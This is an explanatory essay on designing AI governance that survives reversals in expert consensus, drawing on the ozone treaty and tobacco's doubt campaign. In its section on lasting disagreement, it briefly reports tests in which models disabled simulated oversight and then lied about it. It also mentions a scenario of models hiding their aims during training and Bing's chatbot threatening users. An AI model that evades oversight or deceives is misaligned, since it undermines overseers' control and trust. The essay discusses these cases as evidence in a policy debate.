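# Planning AI governance that survives reversals in expert consensus

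## What expert consensus is and how it changes

Governments usually rely on experts when they regulate a hazard. For example, toxicologists advise on how much arsenic drinking water may contain, officials turn that advice into a legal limit, and when somebody objects, the officials cite the toxicologists. This works while the advice stays the same. But if officials have defended the limit only by saying that experts agree, they lose that defence when the toxicologists begin to disagree, even if the limit still protects people. Governments can also be unprepared for experts to become more worried. If a government sets up an agency when experts see little danger, gives it a small staff and asks it mainly to reassure the public, the agency will lack the powers and plans to respond if those experts later become alarmed.

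Researchers disagree about how dangerous the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are or will become, and new evidence could push their opinions either way. Anyone who wants AI rules and agencies to last needs to know what kind of agreement supports them and, when that agreement shifts, what kind of change is under way.

### What counts as a consensus

Expert consensus is broad agreement on a claim among the people who study it. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, adds that the agreement must rest on rigorous evidence that has built up over time. The agreement need not be total. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, gives the example of HIV. A few scientists deny that the virus causes AIDS, but universities teach that it does, doctors treat patients on that basis, and the dissenters get almost no hearing,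 so it is fair to speak of a consensus. Another philosopher, Aviezer Tucker, requires complete agreement among experts, a standard that hardly any scientific claim would meet. Under Miller's looser standard, a planner can look at textbooks, treatment guidelines and research programmes to see what a field takes for granted, without polling its members.

Policy debates often treat other things, such as panel reports, as expert consensus. A panel report is a text that a chosen group has agreed to publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the best-known synthesis of evidence on AI risk, had guidance from more than 100 experts and from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, but it warns that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or government. A panel can also look more united than it is. In 1956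 the US National Academy of Sciences issued a consensus statement on the biological effects of atomic radiation in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. Miller, drawing on work by John Beatty, writes that the geneticists feared losing the subject to physicists if they appeared divided, and believed that the public coped badly with scientific uncertainty.

A survey median is the middle answer when experts give numbers, and it can be calculated however much they disagree. If five researchers put the chance of some disaster at 1 per cent and five put it at 41 per cent, the median is 21 per cent, a figure that none of them believes. Even close agreement in a survey can mislead. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* takes up Steve Fuller's idea of an accidental consensus, in which people reach the same answer separately and for their own reasons,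 perhaps having understood the question differently. Fuller contrasts this with a group that decides one question together by shared standards of evidence.

A public letter shows that its signatories agree with it, but gives no information about people who declined to sign or never received it. Bommasani similarly argues that AI policy papers with long author lists show progress towards agreement inside small coalitions but cannot replace a large, open process.

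A real consensus may still be wrong, and Miller proposes conditions under which outsiders can reasonably trust one. The experts should share terms and standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence should point the same way, and the agreement should span people with different backgrounds and interests. To show why interests matter, Miller imagines a unanimous finding that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, backed by solid-looking studies of several types, all paid for by tobacco companies. AI research is weak on the condition about interests. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top twenty organisations by papers accepted at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. They also cite research finding that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point taken money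 or a job from a big technology company. A consensus among AI researchers in either direction would need to be checked for the influence of these ties.

### Four ways agreement shifts

Agreement that a hazard is real hardens when it grows wider and more confident as evidence comes in. Agreement on human-caused global warming has hardened since the 1980s. Concern erodes when it fades because evidence shows the hazard to be smaller than people feared. Biologists' early worries about recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, eroded in the later 1970s.

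Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that interested parties create or exaggerate to delay action. The standard case is the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking. Manufactured alarm is the reverse charge, that interested parties exaggerate a danger for their own advantage. Clear historical examples of it are harder to find. The 1956 radiation statement comes close, since the geneticists hid their differences partly to keep authority over the subject, but Miller does not suggest that they overstated the danger. In AI, the charge might be that a large developer gains from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or that a campaigning organisation raises money more easily from frightened donors.

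A reversal happens when hardening or erosion changes the prevailing expert view enough to change what a policy-maker should do. Manufactured doubt or alarm can look like a reversal even though most experts have not changed their minds. The right response depends on which has happened. When evidence shows a hazard to be larger or smaller than it seemed, the rule should tighten or loosen, and an agency that refuses is putting its past decisions ahead of the public interest. When the apparent change comes from a campaign, the rule should stay as it is, because otherwise anyone with enough money could buy a change in it. A regulator who mistakes erosion for a campaign keeps unnecessary burdens in place and accuses honest scientists of bad faith, while one who mistakes a campaign for erosion gives the campaigners the delay they wanted.

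The wording of a request for more evidence is a poor guide to whether the request is justified. Casper and colleagues print three unattributed pleas for more evidence before action and ask the reader to guess who made them. The speakers are a cancer doctor testifying to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, the climate sceptic Fred Singer in 1990, and a group of members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024. The pleas sound alike, but that doesn't show that the 2024 group was wrong. A request for more evidence is sometimes correct, and the group's statement that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models was hard to dispute at the time.

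Financial ties are a better clue, though not a conclusive one. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article in favour of evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research; Bommasani, the lead author, was not among them. An undisclosed interest justifies checking an argument, but it is only weak grounds for rejecting it.

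Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner, whose account Miller summarises, offer a firmer test for dissent that damages knowledge. They look for four features together:

- wrongly rejecting the disputed claim would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research breaks established standards;
- it guards producers against risk at the expense of the public;
- producers and the public are largely different people.

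They devised the test with climate scepticism in mind, so it detects only false reassurance. A planner could also apply it to alarming research, asking whether that research broke the same standards and whether those who raised the alarm would escape the cost of the rules they wanted. Both versions have a weakness when applied to AI, because they presuppose established standards, and Bengio and colleagues describe the methods for measuring AI capabilities and their effects as immature and fragmented.

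### When there is no consensus to reverse

Hardening and erosion change the strength of a prevailing view, but experts have no prevailing view on the gravest AI risks. The clearest example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only through enormous sacrifice, if at all. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the probability of this outcome as particularly contested compared with other AI risks. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that expert opinion still varied greatly. Some researchers consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

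Bengio and colleagues trace the split to disagreements about what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to act against human intentions, and where people will deploy them. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities may still give a low estimate of the risk because they trust companies and governments to keep such systems away from power grids and banks. Experiments have not settled the disagreement, partly because each camp can interpret the same result differently. In one set of laboratory tests, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. A worried reader can reasonably see this as an early form of behaviour that will grow with capability, while a sceptic can reasonably see a model following an extreme instruction in an artificial setting.

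Lasting disagreement of this kind currently fits AI better than any of the four shifts, and it requires a different response. Planners who wait for experts to converge may wait for decades, and those who treat the louder camp's view as the consensus will be relying on agreement that doesn't exist.

Experts who disagree about the size of a danger can still agree on other things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) brought together more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. They agree on which research is most urgent, such as tests that still work when a model can tell that someone is testing it. They call this a scientific consensus on research priorities, not a policy document, and endorsing it doesn't commit anyone to a view of how likely catastrophe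 is. Bommasani points to a similar agreement on method: researchers have largely accepted that the danger of releasing a model openly should be judged by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to what existing technology already makes possible, but they still disagree about the size of that risk.

Pressing experts for a single joint answer can also lead them to understate extreme risks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, reaches its conclusions by discussion instead of voting and uses standard terms for uncertainty. Critics say that the search for agreement still draws its reports towards expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. Bommasani observes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a body that reported only what all its members accepted would have very little to report on loss of control.

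### When the government changes and the science does not

Governments can also drop rules when expert opinion has not changed. At the 2023 AI summit in Britain, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, said that the United States would address the "full spectrum of AI risk". Her successor, J.D. Vance, opened his speech at the Paris summit in February 2025 by saying, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Researchers had not reversed their views between the two speeches, but American voters had elected a different government. The first International AI Safety Report, published only weeks before Vance spoke, treated the gravest risks as open questions that needed preparation.

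The same election led to the end of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report safety test results for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Researchers had not settled whether computing power is a sensible proxy for risk, and they still disagree.

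Elected governments are entitled to weigh the same risk differently, so a government with other priorities may drop a rule even when the evidence for it is strong. Planners therefore need a way to revise a rule when the evidence changes, as well as legal footing, funding and public support that can outlast one administration. If a change of government is confused with a change in the evidence, scientists may come under pressure to sound as if their assessment has changed when it has not. Tony Oweke argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that bodies linking science to policy need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that they lose authority when the two fall out of balance.

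### Who governs AI risk now

Several kinds of institution govern AI or inform its governance, and each uses experts differently. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, California's SB 53 and South Korea's framework act on AI are binding laws, while China's national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is non-binding guidance. Lawmakers rely on experts for technical standards, sometimes before those standards exist. For example, the EU act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them in line with the "state of the art", but Bommasani points out that researchers have not agreed what that is. Scientific panels, such as the group behind the International AI Safety Report and the UN's new panel, are assessment bodies that report what the evidence shows and how far experts agree but do not make rules. Government testing institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute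 and its counterparts in Japan and South Korea, employ experts to examine models and produce evidence directly. AI companies publish safety frameworks, which commit them to apply given safeguards when their models reach given capabilities. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Companies depend on experts to decide which capabilities matter and how to detect them. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

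### The evidence dilemma

All these institutions face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out useless or harmful, and one that waits for clear evidence may act too late. The same problem is central to the *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also adopts the idea and treats gathering more evidence as a task for policy in its own right.

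The choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for more is harder when people get less warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but argues against waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. It proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until the relevant capabilities are closer, when safeguards are easier to design and the worry may have proved unfounded. This assumes that AI capability does not usually jump when the resources behind it grow smoothly. If that assumption is wrong, a deferred risk may arrive before its safeguard. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes such a scenario, in which progress is extremely fast and systems commonly hide their real aims during training. Waiting until the danger was obvious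 might then leave too little time to prepare.

Others doubt that the dilemma justifies much early action. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed the 2024 AI safety bill, arguing that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe mean little because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. This is a serious objection to any rule that depends on such estimates.

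Casper and colleagues reply that lawmakers who postpone disclosure rules until they have better evidence also delay that evidence, because companies hold much of it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening its users in February 2023, Microsoft patched the problem and never published an account of its cause. The reply is a strong argument for evidence-seeking measures, which are rules whose main effect is to produce information about a hazard, such as a duty to report incidents. It is a much weaker argument for limits on what companies may build, because those limits have the drawbacks that sceptics worry about.

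Separating the two sorts of rule also makes manufactured doubt less effective. Kirstin Borgerson, another philosopher whom Miller discusses, argues that interested parties gain less from spreading uncertainty when the public accepts that acting can require less certainty than knowing. A reporting duty needs only a plausible hazard, so casting doubt on the hazard's size does little to delay it. The camps in the AI debate disagree less about such duties than their language suggests. The 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise also calls for incident reporting and monitoring of AI systems. It does not specify what part regulators should play, whereas Casper and colleagues want governments to require such measures.

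## Ozone: rules written while the estimates were still moving

In the 1970s and 1980s governments had to decide what to do about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that chemists suspected of thinning the ozone layer. Between 1976 and 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences more than doubled its estimate of the eventual damage, then twice cut it by more than half. For most of that time nobody had measured any ozone loss. Governments still agreed on a treaty in 1987, and they have tightened it many times since.

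### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it sits in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up, where it absorbs nearly all of the ultraviolet light that harms living things. If ozone thins, more of that light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer.

Manufacturers liked CFCs because they hardly react with anything. They don't burn, they have no smell and they are barely toxic, so companies used them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was the problem:

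1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or break down in the lower atmosphere. They last for decades, and air currents slowly carry them up to the stratosphere.
2. There they meet short-wave ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground. The light knocks a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>.
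4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>. The chlorine is free again and returns to step 3.

Chlorine therefore acts as a catalyst, destroying ozone without being used up. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to an article of the time in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. The destruction stops when chlorine combines with other gases to form hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, which do not react with ozone. Chemists call these compounds reservoirs. To forecast the damage, modellers had to work out how much chlorine would be free at any time and how much would be held in reservoirs. This depended on the speeds of dozens of reactions that laboratories were still measuring.

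### Four estimates in eight years

In June 1975 a federal task force put off any decision on CFCs until the Academy reported. The Academy's committee reported in September 1976. It expected an eventual ozone loss of 2 to 20 per cent, with a best estimate of about 7 per cent, if the world went on releasing CFCs at the 1973 rate. The loss would build slowly, at about 0.1 per cent a year at first. Past releases had probably destroyed 0.5 per cent already, but natural swings of up to 5 per cent either way would hide a change that small.

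The committee thought some regulation would almost certainly be needed eventually, but it saw little harm in waiting two years for better measurements. It compared halving CFC releases in 1977 with halving them in 1979 and found that the delay would change ozone loss at any later date by no more than one-sixth of 1 per cent.

Federal agencies began to act within a month anyway. The Food and Drug Administration proposed banning CFCs from hair sprays and deodorants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission followed. Aerosols were a good target because, according to *Resources*, non-essential sprays accounted for over half of worldwide CFC releases, while home refrigeration, which matters for health, accounted for less than 1 per cent. The alternatives had drawbacks, since hydrocarbons burn and pumps spray unevenly, but these sprays were not essential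 to health. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, records that the spray manufacturer Johnson Wax gave up CFCs in June 1975 and that Oregon banned them from aerosols the same month. The federal ban on CFCs in most aerosols took effect in October 1978. Most European countries and Japan were more cautious.

The Academy's next estimate, in November 1979, was much higher, with an expected ozone loss of 16.5 per cent, half of it within 30 years (Jacobs 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). A British government report of the same period said scientists understood ozone too poorly for such figures to mean much. American officials took the new estimate seriously, and in April 1980 the EPA announced that it intended to freeze all CFC production at 1979 levels. In October it published an outline of further rules.

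Those rules stalled after President Reagan, who wanted less regulation, took office in January 1981. That July, witnesses attacked the EPA's outline at hearings in Washington on how it would affect small businesses. The Academy first lowered its estimate eight months later, in March 1982, to between 5 and 9 per cent, and lowered it again in February 1984, to between 2 and 4 per cent. The change of government therefore started the stall, and the lower estimates then gave officials little reason to end it.

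The estimates of ozone loss changed for legitimate scientific reasons. Laboratories remeasured a few important reactions and found rates quite different from the accepted ones, which first raised the forecast loss and then lowered it. Modellers also began to account for rising carbon dioxide and methane, which offset part of the loss. CFC makers welcomed the lower figures but were not responsible for them. To a careful official in 1984, the case for regulation would have seemed to be weakening.

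In 1976 the first committee allowed for a range of 2 to 20 per cent, and each later estimate, from 16.5 per cent down to 2 per cent, fell within it. Officials and journalists followed the central figure rather than the range, so ordinary movement within that wide range looked to them like a series of reversals.

### The hole that no model contained

In October 1984, eight months after the lowest estimate, a British team led by Joe Farman detected a springtime ozone loss of about 40 per cent over Antarctica. The team published in May 1985, and by August the NASA scientist Donald Heath was showing satellite images of the same hole. NASA's satellite had been recording the low values for some time, but the data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

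Nobody had forecast anything like this, because the models contained only reactions between gases, and the reactions that matter over Antarctica take place on solid surfaces. In the polar winter, strong winds circle the continent and cut off the air inside, which becomes so cold that thin clouds form in the normally cloudless stratosphere. On the cloud particles the two reservoirs, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, react with each other and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine into single atoms, which destroy much of the ozone in a few weeks. According to the NJIT chronology, the first papers on these clouds came from two research groups in June 1986.

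Chemists had already misjudged chlorine nitrate once. In 1976 they realised that it was more stable than they had thought, and they lowered their forecasts of ozone loss because the compound would keep chlorine from destroying ozone. They were right about most of the atmosphere, but over Antarctica the compound stored chlorine through the winter and released it in spring.

An estimate can fall while the real danger grows if the model leaves out a mechanism, even when every laboratory measurement behind it is correct. The range around the estimate doesn't account for such omissions. The Academy's 1984 range was far narrower than its 1976 range, but it reflected only uncertainty about reactions that the modellers had included. An official who receives a lower estimate should ask what the model leaves out and whether anyone is measuring the hazard directly. Farman's team could compare 1984 with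 earlier decades only because British scientists had measured ozone from the same Antarctic station since the 1950s, long before anyone worried about CFCs. If their funders had cut the programme in 1982 because the danger seemed to be shrinking, the hole would have gone unnoticed for longer.

The same caution applies to alarming estimates. In June 1987 Heath reported that satellites had detected a 4 per cent ozone loss in seven years. The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists sponsored by NASA to check the finding, found that part of the apparent loss came from the satellite instrument, which had deteriorated in orbit. The real loss was smaller, though still larger than the models predicted. A missing mechanism is also no reason to ignore every reassuring result, since adding it to the model could lower the estimated hazard as easily as raise it.

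The Academy committee's 1976 calculation was correct for the slow, even ozone loss it had modelled, but it could not include the mechanism behind the Antarctic losses, which nobody knew about at the time. The committee also assumed that the delay would last two years, but it set no date for a decision and named no finding that would require one. The first international limits took effect in 1989, ten years after the end of the delay that the committee had judged would do little harm.

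### A treaty for unsettled science

Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before Farman's paper appeared. They had failed to agree on limits. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to ban aerosols, as they had largely done, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which its companies had not yet reached. The convention therefore committed its members only to research, exchange information and meet regularly, and it allowed them to add binding protocols later. Countries could join without accepting any particular estimate of the damage.

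By late 1986 the politics had changed. In June, CFC makers said that safe substitutes might be possible if the price was high enough. In September, an industry lobby group accepted limits on growth, and DuPont, the largest producer, called for worldwide limits. In December the United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent. Senior American officials resisted, and by April 1987 the proposal had shrunk to a 50 per cent cut.

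The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to freeze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it to 20 per cent below those levels from 1993 and 50 per cent below from 1998. Scientists were still arguing about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, so the negotiators left it out of their calculations. They relied instead on the older theory that CFCs would slowly thin ozone everywhere, and they wrote the treaty so that members could revise it.

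From 1990, and at least every four years after that, the members must reassess the limits in light of current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and they must convene panels of experts beforehand. There are now three panels, covering the state of the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and cost. The members make the decisions after the panels report. In July 2026, for example, the technology panel gave delegates a first estimate of how much money developing countries would need for 2027 to 2029, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The members agreed on the amount in November.

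The Montreal Protocol's most unusual device is the adjustment, which lets members change the size and timing of cuts in any substance the treaty already covers. An adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, whereas a treaty amendment normally binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. Members must try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough. Since 1990 that majority has had to include majorities of both developing and industrial countries. Adding a new substance still takes an amendment. Governments thus agreed once to control a chemical and left the pace of cuts to later meetings, when they would have better evidence.

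The negotiators also allowed for the possibility that later evidence would show less danger. The final step, from a 20 per cent cut to a 50 per cent cut, would go ahead unless two-thirds of the members, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it after seeing the expert assessments. A country that thought the evidence might weaken could sign knowing that the final step could be stopped. Because the cut was the default, a deadlock would leave it in place. The whole arrangement is an early case of planned adaptation, in which rule-makers commit in advance both to review a rule and to gather the evidence the review will need.

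Two further provisions were aimed at countries that might not join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them, so a country that refused to join lost access to most of the market. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay their additional costs. In Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on a budget of US$695 million for the fund for the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Of that, $360 million is new money and the rest is unspent funds.

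### The tightenings from 1990 on

The 1987 limits would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the stratosphere, because CFCs last so long that the total keeps rising even after a 50 per cent cut. The first reviews showed this, and by then scientists had confirmed that chlorine caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Members changed the treaty repeatedly over the next 25 years. The end dates in the table below are for industrial countries unless marked otherwise.

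| Meeting | Adjustments (binding without ratification) | Amendments (needing ratification) |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End of CFCs and halons (fire-fighting gases) by 2000 | Adds two chlorine solvents; creates the fund |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End of halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996 | Adds HCFCs (weaker substitutes for CFCs) and methyl bromide (a pesticide) |
| Vienna, 1995 | End of methyl bromide by 2010 | None |
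| Montreal, 1997 | End of methyl bromide by 2005 | Requires licences for trade in controlled substances |
| Beijing, 1999 | Lower limits on production for developing countries' needs | Adds another solvent; limits HCFC production |
| Montreal, 2007 | End of HCFCs by 2020, and by 2030 in developing countries, ten years earlier than before | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | Adds HFCs, with cuts of 80 per cent or more by the late 2040s |

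In five years, the treaty's required cut in CFCs rose from 50 per cent to a complete phase-out, and members then brought the deadline forward. Both changes were adjustments, so members did not have to wait for parliaments to ratify them. The Kigali Amendment went beyond the treaty's original purpose by covering hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), the Ozone Secretariat's tenth-anniversary briefing, reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

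### The ozone layer in 2026

The scientific panel has released only part of its newest assessment. NOAA, the US agency that helps run the assessment, lists a 55-page executive summary on its project page, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and gives the end of 2026 as the date for the full report. NOAA's timetable shows how much checking is involved. Authors had to revise a first draft, send a second to outside reviewers, and cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June. They spent a week in Geneva in July going through the summary.

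The last complete assessment, from 2022, projected that with current policies ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The World Meteorological Organization repeats those dates in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* and adds that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since peaking around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

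A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery or the treaty's success. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, and WMO (2026) put its maximum ozone deficit more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. In *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), a press release from the Colorado research institute CIRES, scientists attribute its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold air, and say that recovery is still on track.

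Feedstock emissions are a slower but more serious problem. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge that assumption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in the magazine Down To Earth, reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. The 2022 assessors had already seen more feedstock emissions than they expected (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). In the summary hosted by NOAA, they also raised concerns about rocket launches and proposals to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere.

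The members have been slower to act on feedstocks than they were on CFCs. They postponed a decision at their November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The treaty's definition of production exempts feedstocks, so removing the exemption would probably take an amendment. Members can use the faster adjustment process only on matters that the original drafters made adjustable.

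### How far the case carries over to AI

Many people treat the protocol as a model for solving other problems. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), by IGSD, an environmental group that promotes the treaty, recommends the protocol's approach for other global environmental limits. But some of the protocol's success came from features of CFCs that AI only partly shares.

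A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. The most capable AI models also come from a small number of developers. But CFC makers had to keep producing CFCs to keep selling them, so a limit on production gradually reduced their use as old refrigerators wore out. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, a later limit on that developer does not affect the copies people already have.

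Substitutes made cuts affordable. Chemical companies could develop them but had little reason to until governments promised a market by restricting the original product. AI has no general substitute that does the same work without the capability that worries people. The aerosol ban is a better parallel, because officials picked uses that caused much of the harm and were easy to give up. An AI regulator could look for similar uses, though they may be harder to find, since the same knowledge that helps a biologist may help a poisoner.

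The largest difference between ozone and AI is measurement. This was not yet apparent in 1976, when the case against CFCs rested on laboratory work and computer models, much as arguments about advanced AI rest on tests and forecasts. But chemists agreed on what they would measure if they could, and they were later able to check what companies and governments reported against measurements of the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China, where production then fell. The treaty's members now face a similar gap for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, because the atmosphere holds more of it than countries' reports can explain. Monitoring is still incomplete, and in November 2026 the members could not agree on how to run additional stations in regions that have few. AI has no comparable independent check,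 since computing power is a disputed proxy for danger and companies hold much of the other evidence.

The protocol's pace would not suit AI either. A review every four years is reasonable for a loss that modellers expected to grow by a tenth of a per cent a year, and even then the Antarctic hole came as a surprise. AI developers release several generations of models in four years. The protocol's drafting would carry over more easily, because a legislature can set a default, a review date and a simple way of changing a number for any hazard, including one it cannot yet measure well.

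The ozone case is less useful to a planner who expects concern about AI to fade. Members have granted exemptions for particular uses, such as asthma inhalers, but every major adjustment has brought limits forward or made them stricter, and nobody called the vote that could have stopped the 50 per cent cut. The treaty's drafters provided for the possibility that the hazard was smaller than they feared, but the evidence never gave members reason to use those provisions.

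## Tobacco: how doubt was manufactured

Unlike the CFC makers, cigarette companies worked for decades to create uncertainty about a finding that most specialists had accepted by the mid-1950s. Lawsuits later forced the companies to release their internal papers, so historians can follow the campaign in unusual detail.

### How the evidence built up

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought the rise came from better diagnosis. Others suspected car exhaust, road tar or cigarettes. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported on a case-control study, in which researchers compare the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Interviewers questioned lung cancer patients in twenty London hospitals and, for each patient, another of the same sex and about the same age who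 did not have cancer.

This gave 709 pairs. Almost all men smoked at the time, but non-smokers were much rarer among the male cancer patients (2 of 649) than among the men in the comparison group (27 of 649). Among the men who smoked, about 26 per cent of those with lung cancer had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of the others. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar results the same year from a study of 605 men with lung cancer.

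Case-control studies depend on what sick people remember. Cohort studies avoid this by asking healthy people about their habits and then tracking who falls ill. In the early 1950s Doll and Hill recruited 40,701 British doctors, whom researchers followed for 50 years, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*. By 1964 there were seven cohort studies, and in all of them smokers died of lung cancer more often than non-smokers, with a combined rate nearly 11 times as high. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) reviewed the evidence and found that all 24 case-control studies available by then also linked smoking to lung cancer.

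A serious remaining objection was that some hidden trait might make people prone to both smoking and cancer. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes the standard reply that such a trait would have to be at least as strongly linked to lung cancer as smoking was, and nobody had found or even suggested one.

In 1957 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health doctor, called heavy smoking one of the causes of lung cancer, and in 1959 he called smoking the main cause of the rise in lung cancer. In 1961 four health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on what the government should do. Kennedy's officials hesitated, and Surgeon General Luther Terry decided to have a committee review the science first. Terry's staff listed about 150 scientists who had never taken a public position on smoking. Medical associations, government agencies and the Tobacco Institute,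 the industry's trade body, could each remove any name without giving a reason.

This excluded the people who knew the subject best, and only one of the final ten members was an epidemiologist. Some campaigners saw the committee as another delay. But the companies had little reason to object to a committee whose members they had been free to reject. In 1964 it concluded that smoking caused cancer of the lung and larynx in men, but judged the evidence on cancers of the oesophagus and bladder insufficient. The Surgeon General's 1982 report added cancer of the oesophagus to those caused by smoking, but not cancer of the bladder, which scientists have since linked to smoking too.

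### What the companies did

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's best-selling magazine, ran the article "Cancer by the Carton". A year later newspapers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar had developed tumours. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), which draws on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, the heads of six American tobacco companies then hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton and agreed on a plan at a meeting in December 1953. John Hill, who ran the firm, persuaded them that paying for science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

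In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. In it they denied there was proof that smoking causes lung cancer and promised to pay for research into the question. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee the same year and hired the well-known geneticist C. C. Little to run it. The committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy-makers a pamphlet that played up favourable studies and questioned the rest. Its methods had some precedent in the sugar industry, which had set up a research foundation in 1943. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director.

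The companies' internal papers leave little doubt about the campaign's purpose. A 1969 document from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, contains the now-famous line "Doubt is our product" and describes doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute told its president that the industry's strategy for nearly twenty years had been "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

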